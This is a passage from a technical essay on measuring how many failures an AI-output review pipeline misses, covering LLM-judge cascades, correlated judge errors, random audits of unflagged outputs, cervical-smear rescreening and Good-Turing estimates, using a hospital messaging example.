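Jung and colleagues tested the cascade on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, using Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges. To measure confidence, they gave a judge five prompts, each with five examples of human preferences, and averaged the probabilities it assigned to each verdict. They aimed for 90% agreement with the majority of annotators, set δ at 10%, and repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data, each with 500 calibration cases.

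| Method | Verdicts accepted | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, every verdict | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, confidence of at least 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, threshold set from the observed rate | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade with the binomial bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The simple cut-off of 0.9 failed in most runs because GPT-4 was overconfident. Setting the threshold from the observed rate also failed in about half of the runs, as expected when the threshold sits right at the limit.

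These judges are now obsolete, so the 55.7% is a poor guide to how much a current cascade would accept, though the mathematics applies to any judge. The random splits also made the calibration and test cases alike, and an operator can't ensure that future traffic will resemble the calibration cases.

### Later versions of the method

Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, reran the method with newer judges on four datasets. They aimed for 85% agreement with δ again at 10%, so about 90% of runs should have met the target. Between 37% and 91% of runs met it, depending on the dataset and the judges. A confidence score trained for the purpose improved every result, but in the worst case still only 43% of runs met the target.

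Jin and colleagues blame the judges' confidence, which did not always rise with human agreement. This is probably not the whole explanation. With a fixed order of tests, a poor confidence score should make the procedure stop early and accept fewer cases, without breaking the limit more often. Noise in the test sets would lower the measured success rate somewhat, but hardly to 37%. The software may have departed from the procedure. An operator should test a guarantee on held-out labels before relying on it.

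Ranking by confidence gets harder when a judge chooses among many texts. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, compared rates of agreement with humans at pairs of confidence thresholds. For one judge of summaries, the stricter threshold had the lower agreement in 14% of pairs with 5 candidates and 34% with 20. A random ordering would give about 50%. Their method first makes a shortlist that contains the human favourite with probability at least 1 − α, then accepts a choice from the shortlist only if the judge is confident enough to keep the error rate within the shortlist below ε. The combined agreement is at least (1 − ε)(1 − α), or 81% if both are 10%. Li and colleagues state that this combined guarantee also assumes the favourite is no less likely to be on the shortlist when the judge makes a confident choice.

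Badshah and colleagues apply the approach to factual answers. Their judge first relies on what it learned in training. If its uncertainty exceeds a threshold, it searches the web and tries again with a second threshold. Cases that are still too uncertain are meant to go to a person. The guarantee holds for any pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but their main procedure searches many pairs for the one that accepts the most cases, so they also report a stricter version that corrects for the search.

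### When traffic or the model changes

All these guarantees assume that new cases come from the same source as the calibration set. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation by calibrating on conversations with one set of chatbots and testing on conversations with others. The method still met its target in more than 90% of runs at every level they tried. But the questions all came from the same website, so only the writing style and quality of the answers changed.

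Other changes did more damage. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tested related guarantees on factual claims and found that they frequently failed on all three of its datasets when the calibration data came from a different distribution. Some scoring methods worked well with one model and worse with another, so a successful test on one model isn't good evidence that a method will work on the next.

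Even a new prompt can invalidate a threshold. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) calibrated a system to keep errors below 10% and then changed only the prompt template. The error rate was 7.8% with a formal template, but with one that asked for reasoning it was 20.3%, about twice the limit. Recalibrating on a few hundred labelled examples brought it down to 6.7%. Prompt changes like this are routine in production. For example, Anthropic's instruction to Claude Code to keep responses short would have been a reason to recalibrate.

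An operator may be able to reuse old labels if the mix of requests changes but the kinds of request stay the same. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to calibration examples whose prompts resemble the new ones. This can't help with a kind of request that the calibration set doesn't contain, because there are no examples of it to reweight. Checking that traffic has stayed the same takes regular audits after release, because no calculation made in advance can show it.

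### Failures the labellers cannot recognise

The guarantee limits disagreement with a label, and the label may not capture what matters. In the summary experiment, the label was the majority view of several annotators. For chatbot conversations, Jung and colleagues had only one human label per comparison, so the guarantee covered only agreement with that person. Badshah and colleagues produced their labels automatically by comparing answers with a reference, and in some tests a small language model made the comparison. A guarantee based on that model's labels limits disagreement with the model, even where the model is wrong.

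If labellers can't recognise a failure, they mark it as a success. A labeller who saw only the draft reply to the man with the swollen calf would approve it, and so would any number of others with the same information.

In the running example, the 88,720 outputs released each day include 160 failures of known kinds and 360 of unforeseen kinds. If labellers recognised only the known kinds, a random sample of 5,000 unflagged outputs would contain about 9 recognisable failures, giving an upper bound of 0.28% at 90% confidence. That bound would be correct for the known kinds, whose true rate is 0.18%. The rate of all failures is 0.59%, more than twice the bound. The theorem would still be true, but a claim that fewer than 0.28% of released outputs are failures would be false.

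Errors that developers plant in test data can leave a similar gap. *Four Ledgers, Not One Score* (Chang and Zhu, 2026) examined synthetic care notes in Japanese, into which a program had inserted a list of known errors. Reviewers checked 31 of these errors, confirming 22 and rejecting 9. They also reported 79 problems that were not on the list. A calibration that used the list as its labels would have counted all 79 as acceptable. A second reviewer might have disputed some of them, since only 3 of the 22 reviewed notes had two reviewers.

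Labellers who see the whole conversation and the patient's record can recognise more failures, and specialists can recognise even more. With such labels, the guarantee has an advantage over a detector's reported recall because the calibration set is a random sample of real outputs, so it includes confident errors and unforeseen kinds of failure in proportion to how often they occur. If the detector misses many of these failures, the bound rises to reflect that.

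### Average error rates and rare disasters

A low average error rate can hide a group of requests that nearly always fail. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.8. It gets 80% right, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its errors all confuse minutes with hours. The model would meet a 20% limit on the error rate, but a person who asked only for conversions between minutes and hours would never get a right answer. An operator could calibrate separately for each group, but would have to know the groups in advance and label enough cases in each.

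The average also counts a clumsy sentence and a missed blood clot as one failure each. An operator can label severe failures separately, but rare events need very large samples. If a random sample of n accepted outputs contains no severe failure, the upper bound on their rate is:

upper bound = 1 − δ^(1/n), or about 2.3/n at 90% confidence

If people label 500 accepted outputs and find no severe failures, the upper bound on the severe failure rate is 0.46%. At that rate, the 88,720 unread outputs in the example could include up to about 400 severe failures a day. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, people would have to label about 23,000 accepted outputs without finding a severe failure. That would take 1,150 hours at three minutes each, and one severe failure in the sample would mean labelling many more.

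### Tiers in series

In a serial pipeline, each tier checks only what the one before it flagged:

overall recall = first tier's recall × share of those failures that later tiers also catch

Overall recall therefore can't exceed the first tier's, as in the cascade for web pages. If a stronger model in the running example recognised 90% of the 1,480 failures that the detector flags, 1,332 would reach a person, and recall would fall from 74% to 67%. The stronger model might still be useful because it could clear thousands of false alarms.

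A looser first tier sends more failures to the second tier, but this helps only if the second tier judges them correctly. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They gave 5,003 grading decisions to two "decision models", which choose from a fixed set of answers and write no text, and to three language models, including GPT-5.6 Luna. The decision models are attractive first tiers because the language models cost at least 16 times as much.

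The language models mostly repeated the decision models' mistakes. On the most confident errors of one decision model, Jev, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts gave the same wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. As a result, a cascade from a decision model to one of these language models was never more than 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen using the correct answers. More expensive language models did no better as a second tier. Most of the tasks involved rating texts on a scale, and an "error" was a difference from the human rating, so some shared errors may come from a shared interpretation of the scale that differed from the human raters'. Those errors matter just as much to an operator who wants verdicts that match human ones.

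### Detectors in parallel

Two detectors can instead check every output, with a person reading whatever either one flags. The pipeline then misses a failure only if both detectors miss it. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of failures that they miss, and ρ the correlation between their misses. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two models that accept the same false claim, which applies equally to two detectors that miss the same failure:

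share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose one detector misses 10% of the 2,000 daily failures and the other misses 5%.

| Relation between the misses | Missed by both | Failures a day |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.5% | 10 |
| Correlation of 0.3 | 2.5% | 49 |
| Completely shared | 5.0% | 100 |

If the misses are completely shared, the weaker detector adds nothing, since the better one alone misses 100.

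Misses can be correlated even if the detectors have nothing else in common. Suppose two detectors like the one in the running example each miss 10% of known kinds of failure and 90% of unforeseen kinds, and their misses are independent within each group. They would both miss the same 16 of the 1,600 known failures (0.1 × 0.1) and the same 324 of the 400 unforeseen ones (0.9 × 0.9), for a total of 340. Someone who knew only that each detector misses 26% overall, and assumed independence, would predict 135. Adding the second detector would catch 180 more failures, but if its false alarms were also independent of the first's, reviewers would have to read about 8,800 more good outputs.

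With three or more detectors, knowing how each pair behaves isn't enough to determine what share of failures they all miss. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of failure and three detectors. In one case, all three detectors miss the first kind, and each also misses a different one of the other kinds. In another, all three catch the first kind, and a different pair misses each of the other kinds. In both cases, each detector misses half of all failures, and the misses of any two are uncorrelated. But all three miss a quarter of failures in the first case and none in the second.

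Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that a system that picks one of several models' answers can't have an accuracy above 1 − β, where β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. Pairwise correlations between the models aren't enough to determine β. All 67 models in the study failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. A mistake in the answer key would also make every model look wrong, so the true share may be lower. An operator can measure the equivalent share for detectors by counting the labelled failures that all of them miss.

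### How often models share errors

Studies of many models consistently find that their errors are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Those models are old, but newer results are similar. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

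A large panel therefore contains fewer independent opinions than it has members. With k judges and an average error correlation of ρ, a common estimate is:

effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation among the models was 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

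By Kohli's figures, a pipeline that flagged every item on which the nine judges disagreed would send 681 items to people and release 319. About 29 of those released, or 9%, would be wrong even though all nine judges agreed. This rate would probably be lower on ordinary traffic, because Kohli deliberately included many items that divide people.

Panels can still help. *SynthAVE* (2026), which checked product data for online shops, used 21 judge configurations that amounted to only about 2.6 effective votes, but the panel still outperformed every individual judge. In the Colombian study, a vote among 15 models was less accurate than the best single model (84.3% against 90.5%), but at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. Flagging every disagreement would therefore expose nearly all the errors, though it would probably require many more reviews.

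Choosing models from different companies does not help much. Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 open models on true and false claims, using probes of their activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. Each model's accuracy mattered at least as much as its family.

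Agreement between models can't replace human labels either. Gorbett and colleagues show that some shared errors are detectable without labels. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, they share an error, whichever statement is true. On three datasets, such contradictions gave lower bounds of 2% to 11% on the share of jointly accepted claims that were false. The actual share was 8% to 37%. Without labels or further assumptions, nobody can prove an upper limit below 100%, because two models that consistently accept the same falsehood can't be distinguished from two models that are right.

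### A guarantee that the evidence can support

An honest guarantee has to name the sample, the people who labelled it and the conditions under which it holds. For the running example, with its residual failure rate of 0.59%, it might read:

The operator fixed the detector and its threshold, then drew 5,000 outputs at random from two weeks of unflagged outputs. Reviewers with access to the full records judged 29 to be failures, none of them life-threatening. With 90% confidence, the same reviewers would find failures in fewer than 0.75% of all unflagged outputs from those two weeks, or about 665 a day. A separate calculation, also at 90% confidence, puts failures they would recognise as life-threatening at no more than 0.05%, or about 44 a day. These limits apply to later outputs only while the requests, the model, its instructions and the detector stay the same. They do not cover failures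 the reviewers could not recognise, and they may not hold for any particular group of users.

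## Checking a random sample of the outputs that were not flagged

The 0.75% limit in that guarantee depends on reviewers having read 5,000 outputs that the detector passed. Reviewers who read only flagged outputs can count the failures the detector caught, but not the ones it missed. In the running example, they find 1,480 failures a day among 11,280 flagged outputs. They would find the same 1,480 in each of these cases:

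| Failures among the unflagged outputs | Recall |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 520 (the actual number) | 74% |
| 5,000 | 23% |

An unflagged audit can distinguish these cases. People review a random sample of the outputs that no detector flagged, and the operator uses the results to estimate how many failures the rest contain. This works only if every unflagged output has a known chance of selection, so reviewing the outputs that users complained about instead would not work.

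### What 500 reviews can show

Suppose the operator audits 500 of the day's 88,720 unflagged outputs. At three minutes each, this takes 25 hours and adds about 4% to the number of reviews. The sample should contain about three failures, since 500 × 520 / 88,720 = 2.9. The chance that it includes at least one of the 360 failures of unforeseen kinds is:

1 − (1 − 360/88,720)^500 ≈ 87%

If the auditors find three failures, each represents about 177 unflagged outputs (88,720 / 500). The operator would estimate 532 misses and a recall of 1,480 / (1,480 + 532), or 74%. That happens to be right, but three failures are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 110 to 1,550 misses, so recall could be anywhere from 49% to 93%, and the sample would not rule out a team's belief that its recall is 90%.

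After ten such days, the operator would have 5,000 reviews and about 29 failures. If nothing else had changed, the interval for recall would narrow to between 67% and 81%, which rules out 90%.

Finding no failures is less reassuring than it sounds. At 95% confidence, the previous section's bound for a sample of n outputs with no failures is known as the rule of three:

95% upper bound after finding no failures ≈ 3/n

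For 500 reviews this is 0.6%, or about 530 failures a day, slightly more than the 520 missed in the example. About one in 19 audits would find none of those 520.

The same rule shows why random samples rarely catch very rare failures. For a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 outputs, people would have to review about 300,000. At three minutes each, that is 15,000 hours of work. At 500 reviews a day, it would take 600 days, which is too long for a hospital to wait if the failure is a missed blood clot.

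### Weighting each reviewed output by its chance of selection

An operator can combine the flagged and unflagged reviews in one estimate:

estimated failures = sum of 1 / (chance of selection) over all reviewed outputs that failed

A failure with a 1 in 177 chance of selection adds 177 to the total if the operator picks it and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds one. The estimate is therefore right on average however bad the detector is. In the example, reviewers read every flagged output, so each flagged failure has a weight of 1. The estimate is 1,480 × 1 + 3 × 177.4, or about 2,012 failures.

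*Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) used these weights to check an automated text-matching scorer by hand. Of the 84 outputs from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reviewers read all 23 that matched or came closest to matching, and a random 20 of the other 61. Each of those 20 had a weight of 61/20, or 3.05.

A cancer database provides a real case with a flagging system. Reisle, Grisdale and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models for Biomedical Fact-Checking*, used a language model to compare entries about cancer mutations with the papers they cited. It flagged an entry if any of three runs disagreed with the entry. Experts then reviewed 90 entries chosen at random:

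| | Entries reviewed | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 14 | 4 (29%) |
| Not flagged | 76 | 3 (4%) |

The flags caught four of the seven errors, or 57%. Reisle and colleagues conclude that editors could find more than half of all errors by reading less than a fifth of the entries. With only seven errors, though, the 95% interval for recall runs from about 18% to 90%.

The team also had an expert read all 278 flagged entries in a larger set of 1,431. The expert could assess 245 of them, and 91 needed action. Scaling the three unflagged errors by 1,153/76 gives about 46 misses in the larger set, and a recall of about 67%. This estimate is rough because the larger review may have defined errors more broadly. Most of the uncertainty still comes from the three unflagged errors, and reading more flagged entries can't reduce it.

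### Choosing some outputs more often than others

An operator can audit more heavily where failures seem likely, as long as the operator knows each output's chance of selection and none is zero. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) sorts outputs into groups by the model's stated confidence and draws a random sample from each group. Badly calibrated confidence scores can still help if the groups have different error rates.

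Sampling more heavily from the riskier outputs would help very little in the running example. The earlier breakdown divided the unflagged outputs into a group of 20,000 with a 1% failure rate and a group of 68,720 with a 0.47% failure rate. The most efficient split of 500 reviews takes about 149 from the riskier group, compared with an average of 113 in a simple random sample. This lowers the standard error of the estimated number of misses only from 303 to 298. The gain is small because the detector has already flagged most of the failures its scores can pick out, and its scores do little to identify the rest.

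Unequal sampling is more useful when a risk score separates rare failures well. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. The chance of selecting an item is proportional to:

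number of views × (risk score + a small constant)

The constant gives every item some chance of selection, even one that the risk model scores as harmless. The risk score affects only which items the system samples, and the estimate corrects for this by dividing each sampled item's contribution by its chance of selection. An unforeseen kind of violation with very low scores would still be a problem, because the system would seldom select it, and a single selection would carry so much weight that the estimate would jump.

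Dobi and colleagues also found that their estimates at Pinterest were only weakly correlated with confirmed user reports, which is a reason not to rely on complaints.

### Using an AI judge in the audit

Pinterest has a language model label the sample, which costs less than a tenth as much as human review. Cheap labels allow larger samples, but small labelling errors can swamp a small failure rate. If the labeller recognises a share r of failures and wrongly marks a share f of good outputs, then:

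measured rate = r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Suppose a labeller in the running example recognised every failure but also marked 0.5% of good outputs as failures. The residual failure rate of 0.59% would appear to be 1.08%. An operator who knows r and f can reverse the error:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

Both numbers have to come from comparing the labeller's decisions with human ones on a random sample, and they can change when the content changes. Pinterest makes this comparison continually and sends suspicious jumps to experts for review.

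Another method uses an AI judge on everything and people on a sample. The operator counts the failures the judge reports, then corrects the count using the audited outputs:

estimate = judge's count + sum of (human label − judge's label) / (chance of selection)

Suppose a judge reads all 88,720 unflagged outputs and reports 400 failures. Auditors then check a random 500 of those outputs and find two failures that the judge had passed and one good output that it had marked as a failure. The judge's failure count for the sample is therefore one too low. Each sampled output represents about 177.4 unflagged outputs (88,720 ÷ 500), so the corrected estimate is 400 + (2 − 1) × 177.4, or about 577 failures.

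*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that this type of estimate is unbiased even when the judge's predictions are wrong, as long as the operator fixes the chances of selection before the audit and draws the outputs independently. A good judge makes the estimate more precise. The paper recommends random human audits as the default when there is money for them, with a panel of AI judges as a secondary check.

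### Rescreening negative cervical smears

Medical laboratories adopted a similar practice long before language models. In cervical screening, a technician looks for abnormal cells on a slide, and a slide judged negative usually gets no further review. US federal regulations (eCFR) require laboratories to have a qualified person review at least 10% of the cases that technicians interpreted as negative. The laboratory must choose cases at random from its whole caseload, include some from patients at higher risk of cervical cancer, and finish the review before it reports those results.

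Laboratories also have to count how many negative slides the reviewers reclassify as abnormal. They use the reviews to set each technician's workload limit and reassess that limit at least every six months. A flagging pipeline could similarly use audit results to set how many outputs it releases unread.

The high-risk cases make the sample less representative, so a laboratory would have to weight them separately from the other cases to estimate its misses. Laboratories also define "high-risk" differently. *Practice Patterns Regarding Quality Assurance Measures in Gynecologic Cytology* (Goyal, 2025) reports that in a College of American Pathologists survey, 78.5% of laboratories included patients with an untreated abnormal smear in the previous year, while 67.3% included those with a recent abnormal biopsy.

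Reviewing a random 10% of the unflagged outputs is better for estimating how many failures were missed than for catching them. In the running example, it would take 444 hours a day and find only about 52 of the 520 misses. In the same time, reviewers could look at every unflagged output for 18 seconds, and they would catch more failures if they recognised over 10% of them at that speed. The Welsh screening programme chose a quick look at every slide reported as negative or inadequate. *Technological advances*, a review of the programme, explains that experts recommended rechecking all these slides for 60 seconds each, rather than 10% of them at normal speed, because the quick check was as sensitive in preventing false negatives. At least two laboratories mixed in slides they knew to be positive to test whether staff caught them during the quick check.

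Some misses are too rare for either method to measure well. *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports* examined negative smears from women in Poland who turned out to have invasive cervical cancer. Out of about three million smears taken between 2010 and 2013, it identified 613 such false negatives, or 2.1 per 10,000 negative results. By the rule of three, a laboratory would need to re-read about 14,000 negative slides for a 95% chance of including at least one. The Polish study instead worked backwards from the cancer diagnoses. Similarly, when a patient has a serious abnormality, the US rule requires the laboratory to re-examine any negative slides it still has from the previous five years.

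A hospital could trace harm the same way, by checking the messages it sent to patients who later came in with a blood clot. This finds severe failures that a random sample would almost certainly miss, but only after someone has been hurt.

### The elusion test in legal document review

In a large lawsuit, one side may have to search millions of documents for those relevant to the case. Software ranks the documents by likely relevance, and lawyers read the highest-ranked ones. For an elusion test, they also draw a random sample of the documents the software set aside and count how many are relevant. Elusion is the share of set-aside documents that are relevant, so it corresponds to the residual failure rate.

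Low elusion doesn't guarantee high recall. Suppose 10,000 documents out of a million are relevant, and the software returns 10,000 documents, half of them relevant. The other 5,000 relevant documents are among the 990,000 it set aside. Elusion is only about 0.5%, yet the search has missed half of the relevant documents. A flagging pipeline can also miss a large share of failures when failures are rare, so an operator should report the estimated number of misses alongside the number of failures caught.

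### When to spend audits on the unflagged side

Teams often read only the outputs a detector flagged because there are fewer of them, which can make the detector look more reliable than it is. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) used a small language model to label 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not, to estimate how much more remote jobs pay. About 95% of the postings the model flagged as remote were remote according to their text, but it missed 55% of those that employers had marked as remote. In the group of postings where remote work was rarest, it missed 44 of the 60 remote postings, though these made up only 1.2% of the group's unflagged postings.

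The missed jobs also paid more than the ones the model identified. Well-paid jobs tended to have long postings that mentioned remote work only once, often near the end. Using the model's labels without correction understated the pay gap by nearly 40%, and labelling more postings wouldn't have reduced the error.

Farahat proposes a pilot audit of both flagged and unflagged outputs to decide where the remaining reviews should go. In a pilot of 350 postings, misses accounted for an estimated 91% of the error in the pay gap (90% interval 58% to 99%), so the remaining reviews belonged on the unflagged postings. When Farahat improved the labels with a rule based on each job's listed location, the share fell to 51%, and the method's recommendation became to audit both groups.

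These percentages apply to the error in a pay estimate, where a wrongly flagged posting does harm. In the running example, reviewers already read every flagged output and recognise its errors, so an operator who wants to measure recall should use all additional reviews on unflagged outputs.

Two details of the procedure are useful for any audit. If the pilot finds no errors in a group, Farahat plans the next round as if the error rate there were at the rule-of-three limit, because planning for a rate of zero would send the fewest reviews to the groups with the least evidence. Farahat also hides the model's label from the readers and shuffles flagged and unflagged postings together, so that the label can't influence the readers' judgments.

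In the LinkedIn data, about half of the postings the detector missed did not mention in their text where people would work, so an auditor reading only the text could not have recognised them as remote. The location field often indicated that they were. When it contained only "United States", the employer had marked the job as remote 98.6% of the time. As with the reply to the man with the swollen calf, auditors need more information than the detector had. The next section covers how reliably they use it.

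### Detecting a change after release

An audit also has to continue after release, because a detector that worked last month may not work on a new model or new requests. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) simulates what happens when nobody checks the accepted cases. The simulated company makes frequent changes to an AI product and scores each one with an automated evaluation. It ships changes with high scores immediately, drops those with low scores, and sends the rest to an A/B test, which compares users who get the change with users who don't. Changes that ship without a test correspond to unflagged outputs.

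Schultzberg proves that the test results from the middle group are consistent with any failure rate between 0 and 100% among the untested changes, so they cannot be used to determine that rate. The table at the start of this section shows a simple case.

In the simulation, big improvements in the evaluation score stopped benefiting users from the seventh period on. The company was shipping about 19 of 150 changes per period without a test. After the sixth period, 31% of these untested changes brought users no benefit or did harm, although the system was supposed to keep that share to at most 10%.

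| Monitoring method | Runs that detected the break |
|---|---|
| Watch only the changes that were already going to an A/B test | 1.7% |
| Also run A/B tests on a random 40% of the changes that would have shipped untested | 96% |

The audits took a median of 3.5 periods to detect the break and reduced the harmful changes shipped after it from 59 to 23 per run. The monitor without audits gave no benefit, and it raised a false alarm in 4.7% of runs before anything went wrong.

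Schultzberg reports results only for a 40% audit rate and leaves the best rate as an open question, so the 40% is not a general recommendation. With 19 untested changes per period, it is only about eight audits. A pipeline that releases 88,720 outputs a day can get far more reviews from a much smaller share, although each review covers one output, while an A/B test covers many users.

If an update to the model in the running example doubled the misses from 520 to 1,040 a day, the expected number of failures in a daily audit of 500 outputs would rise from about three to six. A single count of six would be weak evidence of a change, because the audit would have found six or more on about 8% of days before the update. But over a week the expected total would rise from about 21 to 41, and chance alone would hardly ever cause such a difference.

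### Estimating how many failures are of unseen kinds

A sample can also provide an estimate of what it has left out. Suppose auditors sort the 29 failures from the 5,000-output audit into kinds:

| Kind of failure | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Ignored a second question | 11 |
| Missed a drug interaction | 8 |
| Gave the wrong clinic details | 4 |
| Relied on an old test result | 2 |
| Four other kinds | 1 each |

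The Good-Turing estimate uses the kinds that auditors saw exactly once:

share of failures that belong to unseen kinds ≈ kinds seen exactly once / failures seen

Here this is 4/29, or about 14%. Dividing the 4 by the 5,000 reviews instead gives 0.08% of unflagged outputs, or about 71 failures a day of kinds the audit has not yet found.

This works because each failure in the sample can be treated as if it were the next one that auditors will find. When one of the 29 failures is removed, its kind is missing from the other 28 only if the auditors saw that kind once. That is true of four of the 29, so the chance that the next failure is of a new kind is about 4 in 29.

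*Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces the method to a 1953 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, based on his wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to facts in training data. If 20% of the birthdays in a model's training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong before any further training.

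A related formula, the Good-Toulmin estimator, predicts how many new kinds a larger sample would reveal. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) describes it as extrapolating from the discoveries so far. For a sample twice as large, the estimate is the number of kinds seen once, minus those seen twice, plus those seen three times, and so on with alternating signs. In the example, the auditors saw four kinds once each and four others 2, 4, 8 and 11 times respectively. The estimate is 4 − 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 2, so another 5,000 reviews should reveal about two new kinds.

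Neither number is precise with so few failures. If an audit of 500 outputs found three failures, all of different kinds, the Good-Turing estimate would be 3/3, or 100%. "Unseen" means only unseen in this audit, so the 71 failures a day may include kinds that reviewers already know from flagged outputs. The estimate also can't include failures that the auditors would not recognise.

The estimate also depends on how auditors define the kinds of failure. It would always be 100% if they treated each failure as its own kind, and zero if they put all 29 under "wrong or incomplete". An operator should write down the sorting rules before the audit and keep them the same from month to month.

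Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, apply the idea to the situations an AI system will meet in use. Blind-spot mass is the probability that a new case belongs to a type with fewer than a chosen number of examples in the data. With that number set at five, they report a blind-spot mass of about 95% for both wearable motion sensors and hospital admissions.

The figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it counts types of case with few examples, and a model may handle many of these well. It also depends heavily on how finely Pal and colleagues divided the cases, and they divided the sensor data especially finely for this comparison. The hospital data contained only 275 admissions, sorted by detailed diagnosis code, so most codes were bound to have few examples. Pal and colleagues write that they calculated their results from the observed frequencies, which give types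 that never appeared a probability of zero, instead of using the Good-Turing formula. They also point out that merging types can only lower the measure, which is a good reason to distrust a low estimate based on a few broad categories.

### Searching for new kinds of failure

Random audits are a slow way to find new kinds of failure. In the running example, auditing 500 outputs a day would find about two unforeseen failures, while reviewers already see 40 a day among the flagged outputs. Audits are more useful for failures that the detector flags less often than it flags good outputs, such as confident answers to vague questions, because hardly any of these reach reviewers otherwise.

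A search can target the answers where failures are likely. Dey and colleagues used one set of answers to have a program learn a rule for finding cases where a model's confidence was misleading, then tested the rule on new answers. The rule selected answers longer than 1,018 tokens, which exposed a type of failure the team had not anticipated. Of the 243 answers it selected in the test, 238 were exactly 1,024 tokens long, so the model had probably reached a length limit and stopped. After that discovery, a one-line check could find nearly all of these answers.

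A targeted search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence than a random audit with the same result. When Dey and colleagues ran 1,440 variations of a related search on smaller samples, none produced a usable finding, and they warn that this doesn't show the scores were sound. The rule of three doesn't apply to a targeted search because the cases it examines don't represent the rest.

An automated auditor is an AI system that writes requests, sends them to the model and looks for faults in the replies. It could try 300,000 requests without anyone reading most of them, so it may find a failure that occurs once in 100,000 outputs. But its requests are not a sample of real traffic, so the number of failures it finds doesn't show how often users encounter them. It can also miss the same errors as the detector, since models often make the same mistakes. People still have to confirm the failures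 it reports.

In clustering, a program groups similar real outputs, and people read a few from each group, including the small groups that a random sample would probably miss. Suppose the program sorts the 88,720 unflagged outputs into 200 groups and auditors read two at random from each. If a new failure affects 20 outputs and they form their own group, the auditors will certainly see it. A simple random sample of 400 would have only a 9% chance of including any of the 20.

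If those 20 failures are instead scattered through a group of 5,000 ordinary replies about painkillers, the chance of seeing one falls to 0.8%, much lower than with the simple random sample. Replies that omit a warning could easily end up in such a group, because they look like good answers for a slightly different patient.

The operator can still estimate the total number of missed failures from the clustered sample, since each output has a known chance of selection. But each failure found in the group of 5,000 would add 2,500 to that estimate. It is safer to estimate recall from a plain random sample and use clustering only to look for new kinds of failure. Once auditors have found and labelled a new kind, the team can add it to the detector's training data and use later random audits to check whether misses have fallen.

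## What human reviewers catch, and what is lost when they read only flagged outputs

Reviewing flagged outputs and auditing unflagged ones both depend on people recognising failures. In experiments, people miss half or more of the planted errors, but in the running example we have assumed that they recognise every failure they see.

### How many errors reviewers recognise

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, asked 12 people with teaching experience to rate 12 teaching videos on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The participants first scored every video alone, then saw an AI judge's scores, from 1 to 5, and its reasons. They said how far they agreed with each score and could revise their own. The researchers had moved some of the AI's scores by at least two points, and 26 of these planted errors were clear enough to analyse. The instructions warned that the assistant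 could be wrong but did not mention planted errors.

The experts caught 44% of the planted errors (29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point ones) and wrongly objected to 10% of the AI's correct scores. After seeing the AI's scores, they changed their own ratings in only 21% of cases with a planted error and 17% of cases with a correct score. Keeping their first rating was often the right response to a bad AI score, so these low rates are less worrying than they sound. A reviewer in a flagging pipeline usually has no earlier answer to keep, so noticing a problem helps only if the reviewer fixes or blocks the output.

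Judging scores for teaching videos is a different task from checking replies to patients, so the 44% serves only as an illustration in the running example:

| Situation | Failures caught a day | Failures that reach users |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers recognise every flagged failure | 1,480 | 520 |
| Reviewers recognise 44% | 651 | 1,349 |
| Same reviewers, but the detector flags every failure of a known kind | 722 | 1,278 |
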